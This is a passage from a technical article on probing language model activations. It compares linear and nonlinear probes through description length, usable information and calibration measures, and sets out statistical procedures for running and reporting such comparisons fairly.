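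Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include this effort in the score. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. How many bits must she send for Bob to reconstruct them? In the version they call the online code, she sends the first block of labels without any model. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its probabilities to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K classes and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on, the total is

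L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. Each block costs its log loss in bits, so a probe that learns from few examples gets a shorter code. Here is an invented case with 1,000 examples and two classes:

| Examples sent | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100, no model | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 60 bits (0.60 each) | 95 bits (0.95 each) |
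| 201–400 | 80 bits (0.40 each) | 150 bits (0.75 each) |
| 401–1,000 | 180 bits (0.30 each) | 150 bits (0.25 each) |
| Total | 420 bits | 495 bits |

XGBoost ends with the lower loss, but logistic regression has the shorter code. A researcher who reported only the final scores would call this a win for the nonlinear probe.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large MLP. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), which makes accuracy look useless as a guide to structure. The online code took 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for the real ones. They also tried ten MLP designs on this layer. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of the designs, while ranking them by code length gave the wrong order for none. They compared only MLPs, so it is unclear how stable the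 ranking of logistic regression and tree ensembles would be.

A third approach makes the type of classifier part of the definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the example of an encrypted message. It contains the same information as the original text, but it's useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. They define the information that a family of classifiers V can use as

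I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected log loss that any classifier in V can reach from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest when the classifier must ignore X. If V contains every possible function, this equals mutual information. For the exclusive-or labels, it is zero when V is the set of logistic regressions and positive when V includes small trees.

With two equally common classes, always answering 0.5 gives a log loss of 0.693. If logistic regression reaches 0.40 on held-out data and XGBoost reaches 0.35, the estimated usable information under this definition is 0.293 for logistic regression and 0.343 for XGBoost. The estimates differ by 0.05, the same as the difference in log loss. Each estimate is meant to describe the best classifier in its family, so a badly tuned probe makes the estimate for the whole family too low.

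Xu and colleagues also prove that enlarging a family never raises its lowest possible loss. A sufficiently wide MLP can represent every logistic regression, so if the MLP has the higher log loss, the cause must be training or limited data. A tree ensemble with a fixed number of splits can't reproduce a sloping function exactly, so it could do worse than logistic regression even with unlimited data.

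Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this framework to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They argue that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing, and that the choice of family is a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property. They also extended the definition to cover a baseline B, such as the identity of a word:

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X)

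The researcher trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activation, then subtracts one loss from the other. This would have avoided the trouble with boosted trees and molecules, because trees that already have the composition as an input gain nothing by reconstructing it from the activations. The same method would work for prompt length, and it doesn't require subtracting anything from the activations.

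Usable information is the most suitable of these measures for testing whether a linear rule can predict a property from the activations, because it is calculated separately for each probe family. Description length is a useful addition when labeled examples are scarce. Mutual information can't be used for this test because it stays the same under any reversible scrambling of the activations.

### A kernel probe for syntax

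White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, offer what looks like a clean case of a nonlinear win, because both probes have the same number of parameters. The probes predict how far apart two words are in a sentence's syntax tree, counted in steps along its branches. The linear version multiplies each word's activation by a matrix B and measures the ordinary distance between the results:

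D = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖

The nonlinear version puts this distance through an RBF kernel, which gives

d² = 2 − 2 exp(−D² / 2σ²)

An algorithm then links the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. White and colleagues trained both versions on multilingual BERT's activations in six languages. The scores are the percentages of correct links:

| Language | Linear | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 |
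| English | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 |

All six gains are statistically significant, and White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. They note that the kernel resembles the formula for attention, which might explain why it suits BERT. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, also found an RBF probe more effective than a linear one on BERT.

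But the formulas don't support that conclusion. For any given B, d rises whenever D rises, so both probes rank the word pairs in the same order. The tree with the smallest total distance depends only on that order, so using the trained RBF probe's matrix B in the linear probe gives the same trees and the same score. A linear probe can therefore find 62.8% of the English links, but the usual training didn't produce that probe.

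The gain must come from what the two probes learn during training. The RBF distance levels off for distant words, so training concentrates on the close pairs, which matter most for the links. White and colleagues mention this effect. It also fits their results on rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words, where the RBF probe did better in three languages and worse in the other three. A linear probe trained with a loss that gives less weight to distant words would be a fairer comparison.

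This argument doesn't apply to an RBF SVM, which adds up similarities to many training examples and can draw boundaries that no linear probe can.

### A direct test for a nonlinear remainder

Most comparisons train logistic regression and boosted trees separately, so the trees have to rebuild any linear signal before they can improve on it. A more direct test would give them that signal for free. Boosting normally starts from a constant score, but it can start from the logistic probe's log-odds instead:

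F₀(x) = w·x + b

The first tree then fits the gap yᵢ − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the logistic probe's probability. Suppose a correct answer has log-odds of 1.0, which is a probability of 0.73, so the gap is 0.27. If the answer falls in a leaf where the average gap is 0.2, a learning rate of 0.1 raises its log-odds to 1.02 and lowers its log loss from 0.313 to 0.308. If many such steps lower the log loss on held-out data, the trees have captured structure that the logistic probe did not.

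This is a proposal, and no published study of language model activations seems to have used it. The closest established method is a statistical test from *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models*, in which Janková, Shah and colleagues (2019) check whether a logistic regression fits by searching its errors for a pattern. They split the data in two, fit an L1-penalised logistic regression to each half, and train a random forest or boosted trees to predict the errors in one half. Then they test whether these predictions correlate with the errors in the other half, after removing nearly everything in the predictions that a linear rule could reproduce. If the logistic model is correct, the test statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, which gives a p-value. *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models* (2015) had proposed a similar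 test for ordinary linear regression.

The p-value depends on Janková and colleagues' assumption that only a few columns matter. This may not hold for activations, because a signal in the residual stream can be spread over thousands of coordinates.

The proposed test avoids this assumption because it relies on held-out log loss, but it needs some precautions:

1. Calculate each training example's starting log-odds with a logistic probe that didn't train on it, for example by five-fold cross-validation. Otherwise the probe may fit its training labels so closely that the trees have no errors to learn from.
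2. Before adding trees, rescale the log-odds with a slope and a constant fitted on held-out examples. If the logistic probe is overconfident, trees can lower the loss just by making its probabilities less extreme.
3. Choose the number of trees on validation data, and allow zero.
4. On the test set, subtract the two losses example by example and report the average difference with its standard error. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 2,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.007.

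A nonlinear probe could have a lower loss even when the signal is linear. If the signal lies in one coordinate, an L2 penalty can keep the logistic probe from using it fully, and trees will pick up the rest. To estimate how often this happens, a researcher can replace every label with a random draw from the logistic probe's predicted probabilities and repeat the whole procedure. The log-odds of these new labels are linear by construction, so any improvement from the trees is a false alarm. An improvement on the real labels would suggest a nonlinear signal only if it is well above the improvement on the simulated ones. This is a rough check, since Janková and colleagues know of no result for logistic regression like the one that justifies simulated data in ordinary linear regression.

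If the loss doesn't fall, the trees may have missed a nonlinear signal spread over many coordinates. It makes sense to repeat the test on principal components, and to train an MLP from the same starting log-odds, because an MLP can combine many coordinates at once.

The result also depends on the labels. On Othello-GPT, an MLP that started from the linear probe's scores would probably lower the loss a great deal if the squares were labeled "black" and "white", but hardly at all if they were labeled "mine" and "yours".

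## Calibration: when a probe's score can be read as a probability

Log loss depends both on how much signal a probe has found and on how well its probabilities match observed frequencies. A probe is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it rates at 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other probability.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the test examples into bins by predicted probability, often ten bins of width 0.1, and compares each bin's average probability with its share of positives:

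ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share of positives in bin b − mean probability in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of examples in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a probe gives 100 examples a probability of 0.9, and 70 of them are positive. It gives another 100 examples a probability of 0.2, and 20 of them are positive. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the probability and the label:

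Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

In the first group, 70 items have a squared error of 0.01 and 30 have 0.81, which averages 0.25. In the second group, 20 items have 0.64 and 80 have 0.04, which averages 0.16. The Brier score is the average of the two groups, 0.205. The calibration gap contributes 0.02 of this, since half the items have a gap of 0.2, and 0.2² = 0.04. The other 0.185 would remain even if the probe scored each group at its true share of positives.

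| Predictions | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.205 | 0.632 | 0.753 |
| 0.7 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.556 | 0.753 |
| 0.45 for every item | 0 | 0.248 | 0.688 | 0.5 |

Changing 0.9 to 0.7 removes the calibration error without changing the AUROC. The last row shows a useless probe that ignores the activations and always outputs 0.45, the overall share of positives. Its ECE is also zero, but the Brier score and log loss penalise it because they measure how well a probe separates the classes as well as its calibration.

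Sampling noise also inflates ECE. If 100 test examples are spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe has an expected ECE of about 0.10, because the share of positives in a bin of ten examples varies a lot by chance. With 10,000 examples, the expected ECE falls to about 0.01.

### Typical distortions

The classic comparison, *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), covers ten learning methods on eight yes-or-no problems with tabular data. Boosted trees and SVMs gave too few predictions near 0 and 1, while neural networks and bagged trees (random forests without the random choice of columns) were well calibrated. After calibration was corrected, boosted trees, random forests and SVMs gave the best probabilities.

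Those tables had many more rows than columns, whereas activation datasets often have more columns than rows. The training classes are then usually separable, and logistic regression with a weak penalty becomes overconfident. Suppose it gives every new example a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01, and is right 75% of the time in both cases. Its ECE is 0.24 and its log loss is 1.16, far worse than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5, even though its predictions are clearly better than chance. A very strong penalty has the opposite effect and pulls the probabilities towards the overall share of positives.

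A random forest can output 1 only if every tree does, and any tree that disagrees can only lower the average. Forest probabilities therefore tend to stay away from 0 and 1. The effect can be severe when the signal is spread over many coordinates. In the artificial dataset, a single path of ten splits was right at most 53.9% of the time. Take 100 such trees that use different coordinates, and let each vote 0 or 1. The majority is right about 78% of the time, but for a positive example the share of positive votes usually lies between 0.44 and 0.64. If 55 trees vote positive and 45 negative, the correct log-odds are

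(55 − 45) × log(0.539 / 0.461) = 1.56

which is a probability of 0.83, not 0.55.

For boosted trees, the distortion depends on the loss and on when training stops. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana used AdaBoost, an older algorithm with an exponential loss, whose scores aren't probabilities. XGBoost normally minimises log loss and outputs probabilities, which start at the same value for every example and spread out as it adds trees. If every tree puts an example in a leaf with only positive training examples, then at a learning rate of 0.1 and with no penalty on leaf values, its probability is 0.82 after 10 trees and above 0.99 after 50, regardless of what share of similar new examples is positive. The probabilities can therefore be too close to the starting value if training stops early, and too extreme if it stops late. Choosing the number of trees by AUROC won't reveal either problem.

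For an SVM, a score of 1 marks the edge of the margin, which might correspond to a probability of 95% on one dataset and 70% on another. When there are more features than training examples, many of those examples can lie exactly on that edge, so their scores are a poor guide to the scores of new examples.

### Balanced class weights

Researchers often give the rarer class more weight so that a classifier doesn't ignore it. The balanced option in scikit-learn multiplies the loss on each example by n/(2n_c), where n_c is the number of training examples in its class. This changes what the probabilities mean. If the true probability is p, the weighted log loss is lowest at a different value q, where

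q / (1 − q) = (n₋ / n₊) × p / (1 − p)

and n₋ and n₊ are the numbers of negative and positive examples. With 8% positives, as in the identifier task, the ratio is 11.5. An example with a true probability of 0.30 then gets 0.83, and an average example gets about 0.5 instead of 0.08.

Subtracting log 11.5 = 2.44 from the log-odds approximately undoes the shift. The shift is the same for every example, so it hardly affects AUROC. Weights can still change the ranking a little, because a penalised probe may learn a slightly different direction and a tree may have different splits. Discarding negatives until the classes are equal distorts the probabilities in the same way. Raw ECE therefore can't be meaningfully compared between a classifier trained with balanced weights and one trained without them.

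### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Both of the standard corrections learn a function from score to probability. Platt scaling assumes that the function has the S-shape of logistic regression:

1. Set aside labeled examples that the probe didn't train on, or use scores from cross-validation.
2. Compute the probe's score s for each of them.
3. Find the slope a and constant c that minimise the log loss of p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(as + c))).
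4. Apply the same a and c to every new score.

In the example with predictions of 0.9 and 0.2, the log-odds, 2.20 and −1.39, can be used as the scores. The best fit is a = 0.62 and c = −0.52, which turns the predictions into 0.7 and 0.2. A slope below 1 means the probe was overconfident. For the forest of 100 voting trees, s is the share of positive votes, and the best slope is about 31 because small differences in the vote are strong evidence.

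Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability:

1. Set aside labeled examples as before and sort them by score.
2. Treat each label, 0 or 1, as a block of its own.
3. Wherever a block has a higher average than the next one, merge the two and take their joint average.
4. Repeat until the averages never fall, then give each new score the value of the block it lands in.

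If the labels in order of score are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the second, third and fourth merge into a block with an average of 0.33. The fitted probabilities are 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1 and 1. Two positive examples at the top are enough to produce a probability of 1, and a single negative example with an equally high score would then make the log loss infinite.

Isotonic regression can correct distortions of any increasing shape, but it needs more data than Platt scaling. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that Platt scaling did better with small calibration sets, and that isotonic regression was as good or better with about 1,000 or more examples. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the ranking exactly, while isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because it creates ties.

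### Medical answers in four writing styles

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) show the size of these corrections for medical questions in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They trained L2-regularized logistic regression to predict whether a proposed answer was correct, using activations from four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the probes on 400 textbook-style exam questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and tested them on 100 other questions in the original style and three rewritten styles. They measured calibration only for logistic regression and tested no SVMs or trees.

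To recalibrate, they used half of the held-out examples to fit the two corrections and the other half to measure ECE. These are averages over the four models:

| Writing style | Raw ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
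| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Raw errors this large are to be expected from a probe with 800 training examples, thousands of coordinates and a fixed penalty of C = 1. Mishra and colleagues suggest that isotonic regression did worse because it overfitted the small calibration set. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because isotonic regression came within 0.008 of Platt scaling on textbook questions. A shift in the scores could explain the rest if they fitted the corrections on textbook answers and reused them for the other styles, but they don't specify whether they did.

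They count an ECE below 0.05 as well calibrated, and only one of the 16 combinations of model and style met that threshold after Platt scaling. But each test half had only 100 examples. If the corrected probabilities were spread evenly across four bins, sampling noise alone would produce an ECE of about 0.08, so the 0.086 on textbook questions is compatible with perfect calibration.

The scale of the scores shifted far more between styles than their ranking did. For Llama-3-8B, AUROC fell from 0.81 on textbook questions to between 0.68 and 0.73 on the other styles. The best threshold was 0.64 for textbook questions, 0.97 for patient questions, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for the colloquial style, so no single correction could suit all four.

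### Random forests on activations

In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) made early use of random forests on activations for this purpose. They studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all now old. For each answer, they took the middle-layer activations at the last token of the question and of the answer. They selected 300 of these 6,000 to 8,000 coordinates using an L1-penalised linear model, mutual information and correlation with the label. They then added 20 features of the output, such as token probabilities and entropy, and trained a forest to predict whether the answer was correct.

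The random forest given both activations and output features had a higher AUROC than one given output features alone on all nine combinations of model and text-generation dataset. On trivia questions answered by Llama 2, for example, its AUROC was 0.897, compared with 0.811. The comparison didn't include logistic regression trained on the same features, so the result shows that the activations helped, but not whether the forest did better than logistic regression would have.

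Liu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that better detection of wrong answers also leads to better calibration. They recalibrated every method by histogram binning, which divides the scores into 20 equal ranges and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its range. The forest with activations then had a lower log loss than the best single output measure in eight of nine cases, but a lower ECE in only one and a lower Brier score in none.

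Some of these figures also can't be right. For any single prediction, the squared error is at most 0.41 times the log loss, so the same limit applies to the averages. On trivia questions answered by Gemma, the reported log loss of 0.392 allows a Brier score of at most 0.16, but the table gives 0.282. Some definitions add the squared errors for both classes, which would double the limit, but another pair in the table (0.338 and 0.334) exceeds even the doubled limit. The two columns must describe different probabilities, or one of them contains errors. The AUROCs come from a separate calculation.

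They chose binning because Platt scaling squeezed the predictions into a narrow range, such as 0.2 to 0.6. A narrow range can be accurate, because the correct probabilities lie close to the overall share of positives when a score separates the classes only weakly.

In a follow-up, *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) trained a random forest on all 4,096 coordinates of one middle layer of Llama 2 and tested it on other datasets. The results cover three multiple-choice datasets: SWAG (everyday situations), RACE (reading comprehension) and MMLU (exam questions).

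| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | SWAG | 0.776 | 0.125 |
| RACE | RACE | 0.746 | 0.081 |
| SWAG | RACE | 0.520 | 0.014 |
| RACE | SWAG | 0.534 | 0.022 |
| MMLU | SWAG | 0.547 | 0.013 |

The forests that barely beat chance score five to ten times better on ECE than the ones that work. They are a real-data example of the useless probe in the first table. On an unfamiliar dataset, the trees probably disagreed, so their average stayed near 0.5. Accuracies of 52 to 53% suggest that about half the answers were correct, so a constant 0.5 would have been well calibrated.

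The forest trained and tested on SWAG was right 70.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.125. Ha and Vo don't report whether it was overconfident or underconfident. If the error came from underconfidence, which is typical of forests, the forest's average confidence would have been about 58%.

A lower ECE is not evidence that a probe has found more signal, because improving a probe can raise its ECE. Adding four output features to the random forest trained on reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD and tested on trivia questions raised AUROC from 0.669 to 0.782, but also raised ECE from 0.082 to 0.154.

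### The same ranking with different calibration

In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees to detect wrong answers from four closed models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The inputs were at most about 20 uncertainty scores rather than activations. The scores included token probabilities, the agreement between repeated answers, and the model's own rating of its answer. A fourth method took a weighted average of the scores, with nonnegative weights that summed to 1.

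They used cross-validation to choose the settings of all four methods by AUROC. Averaging their results over 32 combinations of model and dataset gives:

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.788 | 0.045 |
| Random forest | 0.794 | 0.040 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.781 | 0.063 |
| Weighted average | 0.784 | 0.173 |

Logistic regression and the weighted average both rank answers by a weighted sum of the same scores, and their AUROCs differ by only 0.004, but the weighted average has nearly four times the expected calibration error (ECE). Its weights are chosen to maximise AUROC, which is unaffected by the scale of the scores, while logistic regression minimises log loss, which increases when the scores are badly scaled. The gap in ECE therefore comes from the training objective rather than from a difference between linear and nonlinear rules.

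The forest had the lowest ECE, even though forests tend not to predict probabilities near 0 or 1. With so few inputs, most of them informative, the trees probably agreed more often than they would on thousands of activation coordinates. Chauhan and colleagues also limited the trees to a depth of 8, which would give many leaves enough examples for a reasonable estimate. The boosted trees' higher ECE may come from choosing the learning rate and number of trees by AUROC.

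Another way to get good probabilities is to train the probe from the start on a loss that is sensitive to calibration. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to minimise the Brier score. Each language model judged which of two answers was better, and the probe predicted whether that judgement was right. Like log loss (cross-entropy), the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss. Radharapu and colleagues also tried log loss and found that the Brier score gave better calibration. They did not compare linear probes with other families of classifier.

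On held-out comparisons from the training source with objectively correct answers, the probes had an ECE of 0.018 to 0.075 across six judges, compared with 0.074 to 0.213 for the confidence that the judges stated in words. The probes were also better calibrated on JudgeBench, a separate and difficult benchmark, but this again is little evidence of a stronger signal. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, the probe's ECE was 0.077 and that of stated confidence was 0.145, but their AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.581 and 0.580.

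On RewardBench, an easier benchmark, the probes were instead worse calibrated than stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.067 to 0.190 against 0.007 to 0.078. The judges were right more often there than in the probes' training data, so the probes' scores were too low, while the judges' stated confidence, which is usually too high, happened to fit their higher accuracy. If the shift is the same for every example, changing the constant in Platt scaling would correct it, but this requires some labeled examples from the new benchmark.

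Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found a similar pattern in an 8-billion-parameter model that predicts world events from news articles. Their chosen probe estimates whether a forecast will be correct. It isn't linear, because it uses sums of products of projected activations over all tokens. Its AUROC was almost the same as that of the model's stated confidence (0.756 against 0.758), but its ECE was lower (0.044 against 0.093). When the model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time.

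The probe was trained on thousands of labeled forecasts, while the stated confidence was uncorrected. Since the two rank forecasts equally well, Platt scaling the stated confidence on the same labels might close most of the gap. Sarfati and colleagues also report that attention-pooled probes ranked forecasts about as well as the chosen probe but were persistently overconfident.

Better ranking can also come with worse calibration. On competition mathematics, a probe on a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for a score based on token probabilities. But the probe's ECE was 0.143, higher than the 0.125 for the model's stated confidence after isotonic regression.

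### What calibration reveals about linear availability

Raw calibration is weak evidence about whether a property is linearly available, because the loss, the penalty, the class weights and the stopping point can all change it without changing the signal. For example, the logistic probe described earlier always outputs 0.99 or 0.01 and is right 75% of the time, which gives it a log loss of 1.16. An XGBoost probe that made the same classifications but output 0.8 or 0.2 would have a log loss of 0.57. The nonlinear probe would look much better, but Platt scaling would turn both sets of outputs into 0.75 and 0.25, and both log losses would become 0.56.

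A gap that remains after equal recalibration is more informative. If XGBoost reached a log loss of 0.50 and logistic regression stayed at 0.56, XGBoost would have separated the examples in a way that the logistic probe did not. That would be evidence of extra usable information, meaning that the XGBoost family can achieve a lower log loss. The evidence would still be limited to these two trained probes, since a better penalty might have improved the logistic one.

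For a fair comparison, both probes need the same recalibration method, fitted on the same examples. Otherwise XGBoost might get a lower log loss only because it had a more flexible correction or more calibration data. The log loss also has to be measured on a third set of examples that was not used to train the probes or fit the corrections.

On the artificial dataset, the forest of 100 voting trees has a log loss of about 0.62, compared with 0.06 for the best linear rule. Correcting the scale of the forest's scores lowers its log loss to about 0.46, which removes 0.16 of the original gap of 0.56. The remaining 0.40 reflects signal that the forest missed.

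Comparing Platt scaling with isotonic regression on the logistic probe can help explain a remaining gap in log loss between it and XGBoost. Suppose XGBoost has a lower log loss than the probe corrected by Platt scaling, but ties with the probe corrected by isotonic regression. The probability then rises with the weighted sum of activations, but not along the S-shaped curve that Platt scaling fits. A linear probe can still rank the examples as well as XGBoost, so this gap would not be evidence that the property needs a nonlinear probe.

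## How to run and report a comparison

In several of the comparisons so far, the ranking of the classifiers depended on something other than the classifiers, such as a default penalty, a confound or near-copies of a prompt in both the training and test data. Researchers can avoid many of these problems by making their decisions in a fixed order, before looking at any test scores.

### Fix the label, layer and pooling first

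The label should be chosen first because two similar-sounding labels can give very different results. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted mistakes in multi-step arithmetic problems and trained logistic regression on the activations of several language models. The probes detected planted mistakes with an AUROC above 0.98, but at the same layers they were near chance at predicting whether a mistake would make the model's final answer wrong. A researcher who chose between these labels after seeing the scores could report either a success or a failure.

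Choosing the layer by its test score leaks test data in the same way. Suppose a probe has a true accuracy of 80% at each of 32 layers, and the test set has 500 items. If the errors were independent across layers, the best layer would score about 84% by chance. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it still favours the probe family with the noisiest scores.

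Researchers can fix the layer in advance, as Li and colleagues did by reading both of their models at 70% of their depth, or choose it using only the training data, like any other setting. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of how models decide whether to intervene, takes the second approach. The same options exist for pooling.

Li and colleagues also fixed their samples, features, splits and rules for interpreting the results before their main analysis used the true labels, and they marked later analyses as additions. This made it easy to spot that their code had fed the wrong predictions into a planned comparison of the two tasks, so they declared that comparison invalid.

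### Group related examples, then split

The next step is to group related examples, such as several responses to one prompt, and keep each group in a single fold. Otherwise near-copies of test items end up in the training data. This favours deep forests and RBF SVMs with a large γ, which memorise individual examples more easily than well-regularised linear probes do.

The right grouping depends on the claim. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) tests whether fault detectors work on unseen pairs of model and task, so it keeps all runs of a pair in the same fold. For their test on unseen identifiers, Li and colleagues decided in advance to report a score only if the data formed at least 25 separate groups, none with more than 20% of the responses. The data met neither condition, so they reported no score.

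Probes can also score well when related examples are kept in the same fold. Goel and colleagues made several versions of each of 500 arithmetic problems, so ordinary folds could put versions of one problem in both the training and test sets. When they kept all versions of each problem in the same fold, the probes could still detect the planted mistakes, so near-copies in the training data did not fully explain the original result.

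### Tune every family inside the training folds

Tuning has to happen without the test data. Nested cross-validation achieves this by splitting the data at two levels:

1. Set aside one of five outer folds.
2. Divide the other four into three inner folds, again keeping groups together, and use these to compare the settings of every family.
3. Refit each family's best setting on all four outer training folds.
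4. Score the fold from step 1.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds, using the same folds for every family.

With ten settings, this takes 155 fits per family.

Every step that learns from the data, including standardisation, PCA and column selection, belongs inside the cross-validation loop. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, warns that selecting features before the split lets information from the test data into training. Suppose a researcher gives 200 prompts random labels, half of each kind, and picks the 50 columns out of 4,096 noise columns that best separate the two classes. If the researcher picks them using all 200 prompts and then cross-validates a simple sum of those columns, the accuracy is about 92%. Selecting the columns inside each training fold instead gives about 50%, the chance level. Standardising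 all the rows together leaks much less because it ignores the labels, but it is just as easy to avoid.

Researchers should also state the hyperparameter search budget for each family. Trying the same number of configurations for every family favours logistic regression, which has only one main hyperparameter to tune. A fairer rule is to keep searching each family until its validation score stops improving, and to widen any search range whose best value lies at the edge.

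### Test once, then repeat with new seeds

Once the settings are final, the researcher scores every family on the test data and reports all the results. Going back to improve a family that did badly would turn the test set into a second validation set.

A single run can still be lucky, because random forests, many boosted trees and MLPs use random numbers in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. This lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average compared with the median seed. The probe design mattered more than the choice of seed. At the median seed, the test loss was 0.064 for a linear probe with mean pooling and 0.025 for the best design.

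Picking a seed on validation data is legitimate, but a comparison is unfair if one model family gets 100 attempts and another gets one. Penalised logistic regression has a single best solution, so its result varies only with the data split. It makes sense, then, to repeat the whole procedure over several splits and seeds and average the results. Because every repeat uses the same prompts, the spread between repeats measures how stable the procedure is, but not how much the result would change with new prompts.

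### A paired test on 1,000 items

Suppose logistic regression classifies 91.0% of 1,000 test items correctly and a random forest classifies 89.5% correctly. Their results overlap as follows:

| | Forest correct | Forest wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression correct | 865 | 45 |
| Logistic regression wrong | 30 | 60 |

McNemar's test uses only the 75 items that one classifier got right and the other got wrong. If the two were equally accurate, each of these items would be equally likely to favour either one. The test statistic is

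z = (45 − 30) / √(45 + 30) = 15 / 8.66 = 1.73

which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.08. A common correction reduces the difference of 15 by 1 and gives a p-value of about 0.11. Raschka recommends an exact binomial test when the two counts are small, below roughly 50, and here it also gives about 0.11.

Separate error bars are misleading here because both classifiers were tested on the same items, and a hard item tends to lower both scores. The 95% interval is 89.2 to 92.8% for logistic regression and 87.6 to 91.4% for the random forest. Treating these results as independent would give a p-value of 0.26. The paired 95% interval for the difference, which accounts for the shared items, is −0.2 to 3.2 points.

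The number of items on which the classifiers disagree can change the conclusion. If they had disagreed on only 25 items, split 20 to 5, their accuracies and separate error bars would be unchanged, but McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.003.

Comparing four families pairwise takes six tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. Raschka suggests first testing all the classifiers together with Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test. If that test finds a difference, the researcher can compare the pairs with a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.008.

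### Resampling whole groups

McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent. Suppose the 1,000 items are four responses to each of 250 prompts, and every prompt with any disagreements has exactly three, all favouring the same classifier. The 75 disagreements then come from 25 prompts, 15 of which favour logistic regression and 10 the forest. Counting prompts instead of responses gives z = 5 / √25 = 1.0 and a p-value of 0.32.

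The grouped bootstrap that Li and colleagues used accounts for this, and it also works for AUROC and log loss. In this example, each round would draw 250 prompts with replacement, take all four responses to each and recalculate the difference between the two classifiers. Thousands of rounds give a 95% interval for the difference.

The resulting interval reflects random variation in the choice of test prompts, but not in training. When Kramár and colleagues compared probe designs, they resampled the random seeds instead. They estimated how often one design would beat another if each again kept the best of 100 seeds. For two of their best designs, the estimate was 51%, practically a tie. Because the two methods measure different kinds of uncertainty, researchers should specify what they resampled.

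### Equivalence and margins

A p-value of 0.08 doesn't show that logistic regression and the forest are equally good, because the data are still compatible with a 3.2-point lead for logistic regression. To claim equality, the researcher has to choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, before seeing the results.

Suppose the margin is 2 points. The usual equivalence test requires the 90% interval for the difference to lie entirely between −2 and 2. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Here the interval is 0.1 to 2.9, so the test doesn't establish equivalence.

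To show linear availability, the researcher only has to rule out that the linear probe is worse by more than the margin, because it doesn't matter if it is better. The lower end of the interval is 0.1, well above −2, so logistic regression passes this non-inferiority test against the forest. It must also pass against every other nonlinear probe in the comparison.

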